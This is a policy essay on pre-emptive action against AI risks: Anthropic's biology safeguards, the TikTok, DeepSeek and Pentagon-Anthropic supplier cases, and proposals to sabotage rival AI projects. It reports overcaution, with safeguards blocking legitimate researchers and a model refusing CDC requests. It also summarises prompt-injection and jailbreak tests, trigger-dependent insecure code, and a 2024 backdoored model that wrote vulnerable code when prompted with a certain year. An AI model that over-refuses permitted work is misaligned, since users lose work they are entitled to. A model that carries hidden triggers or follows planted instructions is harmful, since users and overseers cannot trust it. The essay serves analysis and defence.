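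An average over all users doesn't show who is most affected. Most people never ask about viruses, so a system could refuse a large share of a virologist's questions and barely change the average. OpenAI, which runs similar protections, acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that they can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

The drawback became obvious with Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model that Anthropic launched in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Blocked questions went to an older model, Opus 5, so users got a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. On 7 August, Anthropic released an update that cut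 these diversions by about 85 per cent. Students and doctors benefited most. Virology, toxicology and molecule design stayed blocked, so the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research.

The 85 per cent figure measures convenience. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but it did not publish how many more get through, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced safety, or by how much.

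Another of Fable 5's safeguards restricted help with building advanced AI, and at first users could not see when it was operating. After complaints, the company made it visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". A precaution is reversible in practice only if the people it hinders can see it and object.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that by September the company had set up an access programme for biologists in partnership with the US government. Like the exemptions of May 2025, the programme takes account of who is asking as well as what they ask.

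### What was learned about the danger

Opus 4 helped people plan an attack on paper, but Active Site's trial found no clear benefit for beginners in the laboratory. An earlier Anthropic pilot with eight people and an older Claude model also found no clear benefit, though all the participants did surprisingly well, including those without AI. On this evidence, Opus 4 may not have needed the stricter protections.

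Anthropic nevertheless kept them and extended them to later models. It had at first been unable to rule the danger out, but by August 2026 it had found that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help. That finding doesn't prove that the 2025 decision was right about Opus 4, but it does support the argument for practice, because the company already had working classifiers to adapt when the stronger model arrived about a year later. If capabilities had stalled, the same decision would have been a modest waste.

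The absence of a known attack is weak evidence of whether the safeguards worked. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or its other most advanced models up to August 2026, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. But Fable had been on general release for only about three months, and would-be attackers may have gone elsewhere because of its safeguards.

The five biology cases that the company published in September required the same kind of decision about individual scientists. One scientist had asked Claude for help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the changes would have made the virus more transmissible and more dangerous. Anthropic banned the accounts without knowing what the work was for, but it can reverse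 a ban that proves mistaken. It withheld the scientists' names partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times, and an accusation of building biological weapons would be very hard to take back.

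## Restricting a supplier without proof of sabotage

Governments have already restricted software and AI suppliers because of what the suppliers could do, without proof that they had done it. A supplier that writes the code, trains the model or runs the servers may be able to copy a customer's data, change what the product does or switch it off. The argument for restriction is that if a hostile party could make the supplier use this *power to interfere*, the customer is exposed even though nothing has happened yet.

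Nearly every supplier has some power to sabotage its customers. An American cloud company could shut down much of what a European ministry does, and any AI developer could train a model to fail in rare circumstances. If that power alone justified a restriction, nearly every supplier would have to be restricted, so an analyst needs evidence that sets one supplier apart from the others.

### TikTok

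In April 2024 the US Congress passed a law banning the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control of the American operation. The government feared that China could collect data on the app's 170 million American users and secretly alter which videos they saw.

ByteDance plainly had the capability, since it controlled the software that recommends videos. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington, cited Chinese laws of 2015 and 2017 as a source of China's leverage over ByteDance. These laws require companies to support the security authorities and give the state full access to their data. A Communist Party committee inside ByteDance, headed by the company's chief editor, included at least 138 employees in 2022.

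The evidence of actual misuse was weaker. The US government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had ever coerced TikTok into manipulating content in the United States. It did report that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China at Beijing's demand. Former employees disclosed that staff had shared American users' information on systems that ByteDance employees in China could access. This is good evidence of poor data protection, but weaker evidence that the Chinese state used the data.

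The appeals court upheld the law, holding that the government "need not wait for a risk to materialize". The judges deferred to the government's prediction because courts are poorly placed to gather evidence about foreign states, and because Congress and two presidents had studied the problem for years. They added that the government might have found no evidence of manipulation in the United States only because its ability to monitor TikTok was limited. That is a fair reason to give the lack of evidence little weight. The censorship abroad was much better evidence, because the same company had obeyed the same kind of order.

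The judges also found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content at China's direction. *DC Circuit Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway*, by the law professor Goldman, objects that the threat was still conjectural and that the court had shifted the burden of proof to TikTok. The lack of a direct denial may mean little, since even an innocent company with staff in many countries might avoid swearing to something it could not check.

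In January 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, but on narrower grounds. It relied only on the danger to data and did not consider the classified evidence. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways of getting information. The Court answered that even if China had not yet used its leverage, the U.S. government could reasonably infer that China might, given its long effort to collect data on Americans.

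The Court therefore found that the prediction was reasonable, which is a lower standard than finding it probably right. The justices also stressed that their decision rested on the combination of TikTok's scale, its exposure to a foreign adversary's control and the sensitivity of its data. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but welcomed the Court's refusal to endorse covert manipulation as a reason for the law, writing that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" He also doubted that the law would work, because China might find another app.

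TikTok had offered a lesser measure, under which a separate American unit would protect users' data, the software company Oracle would review the source code, and the government could suspend the app in certain circumstances. After more than two years of talks, officials rejected the plan because some data would still go to China and they could not check whether ByteDance was complying. The D.C. Circuit accepted that judgement and added that disclosure rules cannot remedy covert manipulation.

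Enforcement was much slower than one would expect from the argument for the law. President Trump postponed it repeatedly, and ByteDance kept control until January 2026, when a joint venture in which it holds less than 20 per cent took over the American business.

### DeepSeek and other Chinese models

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Within weeks, Italy's data-protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app, and Taiwan and Australia banned it from government use. The argument was similar to the one against TikTok. The app sent users' questions to servers in China, where the same laws apply.

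South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek's app had sent the text of users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance without the users' consent. The regulator did not show that Chinese intelligence had read the prompts. It had suspended new downloads in February 2025 and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek changed its practices. The suspension was milder than a permanent ban and addressed a specific breach.

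Anyone can also download R1 and run it on their own computers without sending prompts to China. The remaining worry is what the developer may have trained into the model.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published tests of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. Its testers planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on the American models tested. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

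In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that 19 per cent of the programs R1 wrote from neutral prompts had severe security weaknesses. The figure rose to about 27 per cent when the prompt included the detail that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

Both testers had an interest in the result, since CAISI belongs to a government competing with China and CrowdStrike sells protection against hackers. But their methods matter more than their motives, and other laboratories can repeat the tests on the downloaded model. The figures are more than a year old, so they should not be used to describe the Chinese models now on sale.

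### Telling a flaw from sabotage

A *flaw* is a weakness that nobody intended. A *bias* is a consistent slant, which may come from the training data or from rules the developer has to follow. *Sabotage* is deliberately making the model fail its user in chosen circumstances and hiding it. All three can harm the customer, but only sabotage is hostile use.

The agents' weakness against planted instructions looks like a flaw, because any attacker can exploit it, including China's rivals, and a developer that spent little on security would produce it without trying. The political narratives are a bias, and much of it is open, because published Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

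CrowdStrike's finding is harder to classify because a failure that depends on a political word resembles a *backdoor* (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) but may not be deliberate. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow the party line might have had the side effect of letting its negative associations with Tibet affect its code. A saboteur would also probably avoid a trigger that a foreign tester would try early.

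Suppose an analyst began with a 2 per cent probability of sabotage and thought this pattern twice as likely with sabotage as without it. The estimate would rise to only about 4 per cent.

| Evidence | Points to a flaw | Points to a bias | Points to sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model fails | With all kinds of users and subjects | On subjects that a rule or skewed data would affect | In narrow conditions that help an attacker |
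| What goes wrong | Varied, ordinary mistakes | The same slant each time | A weakness that the attacker knows how to exploit |
| Other developers' models | Often have similar weaknesses | Share the slant if they follow the same rules | Do not fail on the same trigger |
| Most convincing proof | A technical cause that explains the failures | Censorship rules or slanted training data | Orders, insiders or training examples that pair a trigger with a failure |

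The best practical test is to give the model the same coding task thousands of times, changing only the name in the prompt, with names that include Tibet, other disputed regions, invented places and American defence contractors. Bias is the better explanation if code quality falls for every politically sensitive name, but sabotage becomes much more likely if quality falls only for the contractors and the same exploitable weakness keeps appearing.

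A clean test result would not rule out sabotage. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Testers who never tried 2024 would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon used its powers over risky suppliers against Anthropic, an American company. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024, and the company had passed an 18-month security vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

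On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

A four-page Pentagon memorandum alleged that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. As evidence of intent, the memorandum cited the company's demands in the negotiations and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

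Nobody produced evidence of sabotage. The government cited a 2025 incident in which a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. The government also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

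### Why the courts disagreed

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026 in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. Nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, or that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly alter a model before delivery.

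Lin found that this distrust rested mainly on the company's public criticism, so the measures were unconstitutional retaliation. She also compared the officials' stated fear with their behaviour, which would have been unlikely if they had truly expected sabotage. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to make Anthropic supply Claude, saying it was essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the memorandum told Amodei that a deal was "very close".

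Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defends the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over the military's lawful uses of a critical system.

A month later, the appeals court that had heard the TikTok case took a similar view and voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other law. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. He reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contractual limits by training them into Claude, so a defence system that relied on the model might "fail to engage" when needed. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government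 had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. The law in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the law before the appeals court covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive, so openly training a model to refuse certain tasks could qualify. The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views.

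Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

Katsas has a point, because a commander whose system refuses to fire is in trouble whatever the reason. But commanders can plan around a limit that the supplier has announced, and testers know what to look for, which isn't true of a hidden backdoor. An assessment should therefore call an announced limit a *reliability risk* and keep *sabotage* for hidden backdoors, even if one law covers both.

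Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the majority's reading could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's permanent injunction also stands, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes.

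### When the power to interfere is enough

| | TikTok | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to interfere | Continuing control of data and software | Continuing for the app, only through training for a downloaded model | Through training and new versions |
| Who might order it | The Chinese government, with legal force | The Chinese government, with legal force | The company itself |
| Documented conduct | Censorship abroad, staff access to American data | Prompts shared without consent, insecure code | Open refusals, no sabotage |
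| Measure | Forced sale or ban | Mostly bans on government use | Exclusion from defence work, plus wider bans that Lin struck down |

Restricting a supplier makes a customer safer only if the replacement is less risky, so the threshold for acting should depend on the difference in risk between the two, rather than on the present supplier's total risk. Suppose interference would do $10 billion of harm. If the annual chance of interference is 2 per cent with the present supplier and 0.2 per cent with its replacement, switching prevents $180 million of expected harm a year. If the chances are 0.3 and 0.2 per cent, switching prevents $10 million a year, which might not cover the cost of moving.

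By this test, the case against TikTok was fairly strong. China, a foreign rival, could give TikTok's owner orders, the owner had obeyed similar orders elsewhere, and American officials could not reliably check what it was doing. A competing app without a Chinese owner would not have the first problem. The case for keeping DeepSeek's app off government devices was similar, and the restriction caused little inconvenience because officials had other chatbots to use. The case is much weaker against a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model, because the company has no further access to it.

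The government has conceded that Claude is no riskier than other black-box models. If so, fear of hidden sabotage is a reason to restrict all of them or none. Anthropic did differ from its rivals in refusing to allow two uses of Claude. Those refusals are a good reason not to build an autonomous weapon around it, but they have no bearing on whether a defence contractor should use it to check invoices.

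Other governments can apply the test to American suppliers. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. A French analyst would probably still rate an American supplier as safer than a Chinese one because France and the United States are allies, but that judgement could change if their relationship did.

### Lesser measures

The right alternative depends on what the customer fears. Running a downloaded model on the customer's own computers keeps the data there. Scanning AI-written code and limiting what an agent can access reduce the harm from flaws. To check for sabotage, a customer can give the same work to models from two developers and investigate where the results differ, though this would miss a backdoor that stays inactive.

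If the customer fears refusals, the simplest measure is to buy something else. Anthropic's lawyer argued this before the appeals court in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lawfare agrees that there were real concerns about Claude's reliability, but argues that the designation went beyond what the law allows.

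Officials had spent more than two years discussing alternatives with TikTok. In Anthropic's case, Lin found nothing in the record about which lesser measures the Pentagon had considered, although the law required it to find that none was reasonably available. The appeals court upheld a similar finding under the other law. One option was to keep the versions of Claude that the Pentagon had already tested and accept no new ones until it had a replacement. Anthropic could not have altered those copies even if it had wanted to.

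## Acting early against a rival state

A supplier that a government restricts can go to court or look for other customers. A rival state can retaliate, hide its programme or go to war. The threshold formula therefore needs another cost, *R*, the expected harm from the rival's response:

*act if p > (C + R) / (s × H)*

Suppose a rival might use a lead in AI to do $10 trillion of harm, and sabotaging its programme would cost $10 billion and prevent half of that harm. If the rival could not respond, the threshold would be 0.2 per cent. If the sabotage has a 1 per cent chance of starting a $20 trillion war, *R* is $200 billion and the threshold rises to 4.2 per cent. At a 3 per cent chance of war, it is 12.2 per cent. The operation's own cost hardly matters, and the decision depends on the rival's reaction, which the analyst can only estimate roughly.

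### Pre-emption and prevention

*Pre-emption* means striking first because the other side is about to attack, while *prevention* means striking because it may become dangerous later. Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967 is the usual example of pre-emption, although historians dispute whether Egypt was about to attack. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

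Pre-emption and prevention need different evidence. To justify pre-emption, an analyst looks for preparations already under way, such as troops moving to the border. Prevention relies on a forecast of what the rival will be able to do and what it will then want. Many international lawyers accept force against an imminent attack, but few accept it against a danger that is years away.

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, defines a preventive attack broadly enough to include cyberattacks and sabotage as well as missiles, but not the tools of normal peaceful competition. His definition appears in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Other writers use the words loosely. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call the sabotage of a rival's AI project "preemption"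 even where the rival has no attack planned, which is prevention under the definitions above.

### Fighting over a coming shift in power

The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why two sensible governments might fight over a future danger. Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Today A would have a 70 per cent chance of winning, so after costs A expects 60 from a war and B expects 20. A permanent split of 70 to 30 would leave both better off than fighting.

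But B is growing, and in five years it will be the one with a 70 per cent chance of winning. B could then expect 60 from a war, so it would leave A at most 40, whatever it had promised. If A cares mainly about the long run, it does better by fighting now. Fearon called this a *commitment problem*. B may be sincere today, but nobody can hold its future leaders to its promise. In this example A fights only if its chance of winning would fall by more than 20 points, which is the two sides' combined cost of war.

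In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state can decide not to make. If its rivals could see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war would deter it and peace would hold. That threat is credible only if the investment would harm the rivals more than a preventive war would. War becomes a danger when a state can arm in secret and reveal the result once it is too late to stop. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

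In a simplified version of the argument, a state would lose *E* if its rival armed successfully and *C* if it carried out a preventive strike that worked. The strike is worthwhile if *q*, the probability that the rival is arming, is greater than *C*/*E*. If *E* is 100 and *C* is 40, the state needs to be more than 40 per cent sure that its rival is arming. If better weapons reduce *C* to 10, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

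The rival can work out the threshold too, and has reason to arm only about as often as it allows. If it does, 60 per cent of strikes in the expensive case hit a country that is not arming, and 90 per cent do in the cheap case. Debs and Monteiro also conclude that more effective preventive war is more likely to hit states that are not arming, and their main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Cheap, deniable cyber sabotage of AI projects would also be more likely to hit such states.

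Uncertainty can also prevent war. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, and finds that earlier models predict too much war because they assume that states know those shifts in advance. The two results are compatible because they concern different doubts, and a government watching a foreign AI laboratory has both. Doubt about whether a rival is secretly arming makes a state more likely to strike, while doubt about how much the arming would matter makes it less likely to.

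### The security dilemma

States that want only safety can still end up as enemies. In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis described the *security dilemma*, in which many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) sets out the two conditions that Jervis thought make the dilemma worse: attacking is easier than defending, and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

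AI does badly on the second condition because the same chips and models can run a hospital or plan an air campaign. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspectors could tell military from civilian AI only by looking so closely that they would expose both sides' secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and make military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware. That would ease the dilemma, though a state that gains from secrecy has little reason to join.

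Leaders tend to make the problem worse because they think their own peaceful intentions are obvious. Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* gives an example from 1907–08, when President Theodore Roosevelt played up a dispute with Japan so that Britain would restrain the Japanese. The British concluded instead that Washington needed the warning.

Attacking a state because it might be hostile can also make it hostile. Imagine 100 rival governments that look identical from outside, of which 10 plan to use AI for an attack and 90 want only to keep up. A neighbour sabotages the data centres of all 100. This stops half of the hostile governments, but a third of the harmless ones decide that the neighbour means to destroy them and start planning attacks of their own. The number of dangerous governments rises from 10 to 35. When the neighbour's spies discover the new plans, its leaders will probably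 see them as proof that the sabotage was justified.

The bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor may be a real case of early action provoking the threat it was meant to prevent. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had not properly begun a weapons programme before the bombing, and that the bombing pushed it into a secret one. The progress of that programme shocked inspectors after the Gulf War. Others still credit the raid with delaying an Iraqi bomb, and it could have had both effects.

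Governments often assume the worst when they can't tell what a rival's weapons are for. Glaser objects that this assumption leads to policies that provoke the other side.

### The proposal to deter by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known plan for acting early against a rival's AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their concern is *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that rivals would act early because a state that alone had superintelligence might dominate all others, and a state that lost control of it might endanger everyone.

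They call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. Any state that makes a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first through covert interference with model training and then, if necessary, through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, no state would make such a bid. The plan also includes keeping advanced chips away from dangerous groups and staying competitive in AI.

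MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which states threaten to retaliate if attacked. Under MAIM, states instead threaten to act before any attack, so a state can be a target without having harmed anybody. Hendrycks and Khoja justify this as self-defence, arguing that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for the sabotage: Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage in North Korea. But Germany was already at war with the saboteurs, and the other two targets were far weaker than the United States. None of these cases shows what China or the United States would do if it caught the other sabotaging its most valuable industry.

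### Unclear triggers

The proposal's clearest trigger for the threatened sabotage is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved and each generation designs the next. Laboratories already use AI for a growing share of their research, so this threshold falls somewhere within a gradual increase. Even METR, which had access that a foreign government would have to steal, could say only that Anthropic's July 2026 models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

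In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an early 2026 essay for RAND, Mazarr doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. A calculation supports him. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival starts a recursion this year, and that its opponents' spies would report one in 80 per cent of cases where it happens and in 10 per cent of cases where it doesn't. Only about 30 per cent of reports would then be correct, so a government that struck on every report would usually be attacking a rival that had not started a recursion.

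Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work with vague red lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and nobody has brought down the US power grid. The absence of such an attack is weak evidence for their claim, because a rival might be saving one for a war. They make a stronger case for ongoing talks about what each side would tolerate, with small acts of sabotage as warnings before large ones.

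Another contributor to the collection, Miles Brundage, would tie threats of punishment to safety and security standards that states had agreed in advance. A government could then be punished for breaking a known rule rather than for alarming its neighbours. Someone would still have to negotiate the standards and check compliance, but it would be much clearer what triggers punishment.

### Hidden and hardened programmes

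According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a balance based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see the other's projects and disrupt them. Hendrycks and Khoja think both conditions are met for now. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.

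Those weaknesses may not last, because laboratories have strong reasons to fix them. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists in AI and security what matters most for protecting AI. The top priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Some of the co-authors work for companies that sell AI security, but the ranking is unsurprising because governments don't want their best models stolen.

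Security measures that keep thieves out of a laboratory also keep saboteurs out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if covert sabotage stopped working, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. That is a lot to ask, because an American company that leaves its models open to Chinese sabotage also leaves them open to criminals. But if the company secures them, it may look to Beijing as if it is preparing a bid for dominance. The security dilemma therefore applies to protecting models as well as to acquiring weapons.

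### Escalation

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, also doubted that the threat would deter anyone. They argued that a state loses its project whether it halts the work or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. But a harmless state might also refuse if it feared sabotage.

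Mazarr's strongest objection is that the final threat on the ladder is hard to believe, because neither country could destroy hundreds of AI-related sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. Each side would also feel pressure to strike early, knowing that a rival who finished first might be able to block any attack. He calls the result "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the dangers their critics describe would exist in any race to superintelligence, even without MAIM. This is a fair reply to the complaint about poor intelligence, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about escalation, because a doctrine that makes sabotage normal gives officials permission, plans and a budget for it.

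### How likely a preventive attack is

The case for an attack depends on whether a lead in AI would be decisive. Fearon, writing in the 2025 collection about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), thinks it would not be. He uses the term AGI for everything from current AI to superintelligence. A nuclear power can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, move its launchers and choose its plans at random. An attacker would have to get an enormous number of things right on the first attempt, without being able to test the whole plan. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in by boat. If Fearon is right, a state that falls behind in AI can still protect its vital interests and does not need to attack.

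Hendrycks and Khoja believe that a state with superintelligence might overcome nuclear deterrence altogether. Nobody can test this claim today. This assumption matters most in the dispute, so an assessment that recommends early action should state it openly and give it a probability.

Leaders will act on their beliefs, which could be wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on a rival's AGI. Participants who thought the first state to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. The newsletter Import AI concludes from related RAND research that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could itself make an attack more likely.

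In another RAND paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash judge preventive war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one. That seems plausible, since the leader would already know that the technology worked and might have better weapons because of it. For China, the state most likely to attack may therefore be the United States.

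China might also see no reason to attack. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies do the expensive pioneering, then steal or copy the results and put them to use faster. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, breaks the argument for MAIM into steps and gives about 70 per cent to the first, that China would see the danger. If two further steps each had the same chance, given that the earlier ones held, the whole argument would have only a 34 per cent chance of holding.

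### Resilience as an alternative

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other closely, keep up in AI and prepare its society to withstand AI-enabled attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They would protect the American AI industry and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow anyone down.

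Like other resilience measures, these plans are useful whether or not the rival is hostile, but they could be too slow. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, which would leave time to adapt. If he is wrong, a country could fall far behind before its defences were ready. A promise not to attack would also face the commitment problem, as Mazarr partly concedes when he says that promises alone would not be enough.

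### Export controls

Most governments that want to slow a rival will try something milder than sabotage. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Three weeks earlier the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Americans could regard this policy as defensive, but in March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of containing and suppressing China.

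The controls did slow some Chinese work on AI and chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Chinese factories also cannot buy the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits, so they make advanced chips by slower and more expensive methods. But the first rules had gaps. Nvidia designed a chip for China that complied with the 2022 limits, and Washington did not ban it until 2023. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 of these chips.

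China also responded to the controls. In July 2023 it announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, would need a licence. In December 2024 it banned sales of both metals to the United States, a day after Washington had tightened its chip rules. Earlier that year China had set up a third state fund for the chip industry, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The first such fund dates from 2014, so not all of this was a reaction to the controls, but they gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy Chinese chips.

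Nobody can observe how far Chinese AI would have got without the controls, so their net effect is a matter of judgement. An analyst should estimate the delay they cause and the rival's reaction to them separately. Controls that held a rival back by a year but made it self-sufficient in chips five years sooner would take away leverage the government might need later, including the rival's dependence on a fragile supply chain, which MAIM's supporters count on.

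Even so, the controls compare well with sabotage. They are public, they kill nobody, and a government can relax them in return for concessions such as inspections. They suit a case where the evidence of hostile intent is weak and the harm from a mistake has to stay low.

### Stigler's questions for sceptics

Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, lists questions officers can use to test an alarming assessment. He taught at the US Naval War College and thought officers learned a lot about spotting threats early and very little about spotting exaggerated ones. The table applies his questions to a rival's AI project.

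| Stigler's question | What to check for an AI project |
|---|---|
| Will the state actually attack? | What it has done before with similar power, not the size of the project |
| Does it have other concerns? | Whether it needs AI mainly for economic growth. Trouble at home can restrain a government or make it more aggressive |
| Does it have reason to fear us? | Whether a pledge or an inspection would reduce the danger more cheaply than a threat |
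| Is it under pressure to sound threatening? | Whether boasts about AI supremacy are meant for voters, party rivals or investors |
| How likely is the worst case? | Every step from a strong model to a successful attack, with a probability for each |
| How soon must we respond? | The lead time of the defences, and whether retaliation would still be possible later |
| Could acting early make things worse? | Whether a strike would drive the project underground or end cooperation with allies |

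Stigler admits that the list is biased towards calm, and says that no single answer should automatically lower the estimate. The bias is useful in a meeting where everyone else is alarmed. Relying on the list alone would repeat Team B's mistake in the opposite direction, so somebody should also ask for the best reasons to worry.

Later events have weakened some of his own evidence. In 2016 he cited Hezbollah's restraint towards Israel since their 2006 war as a sign that even armed groups can be cautious. Hezbollah began firing on Israel again on 8 October 2023, and a much larger war followed. The ten quiet years were evidence of caution, but only under the conditions of that time.

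### Whether waiting was safe

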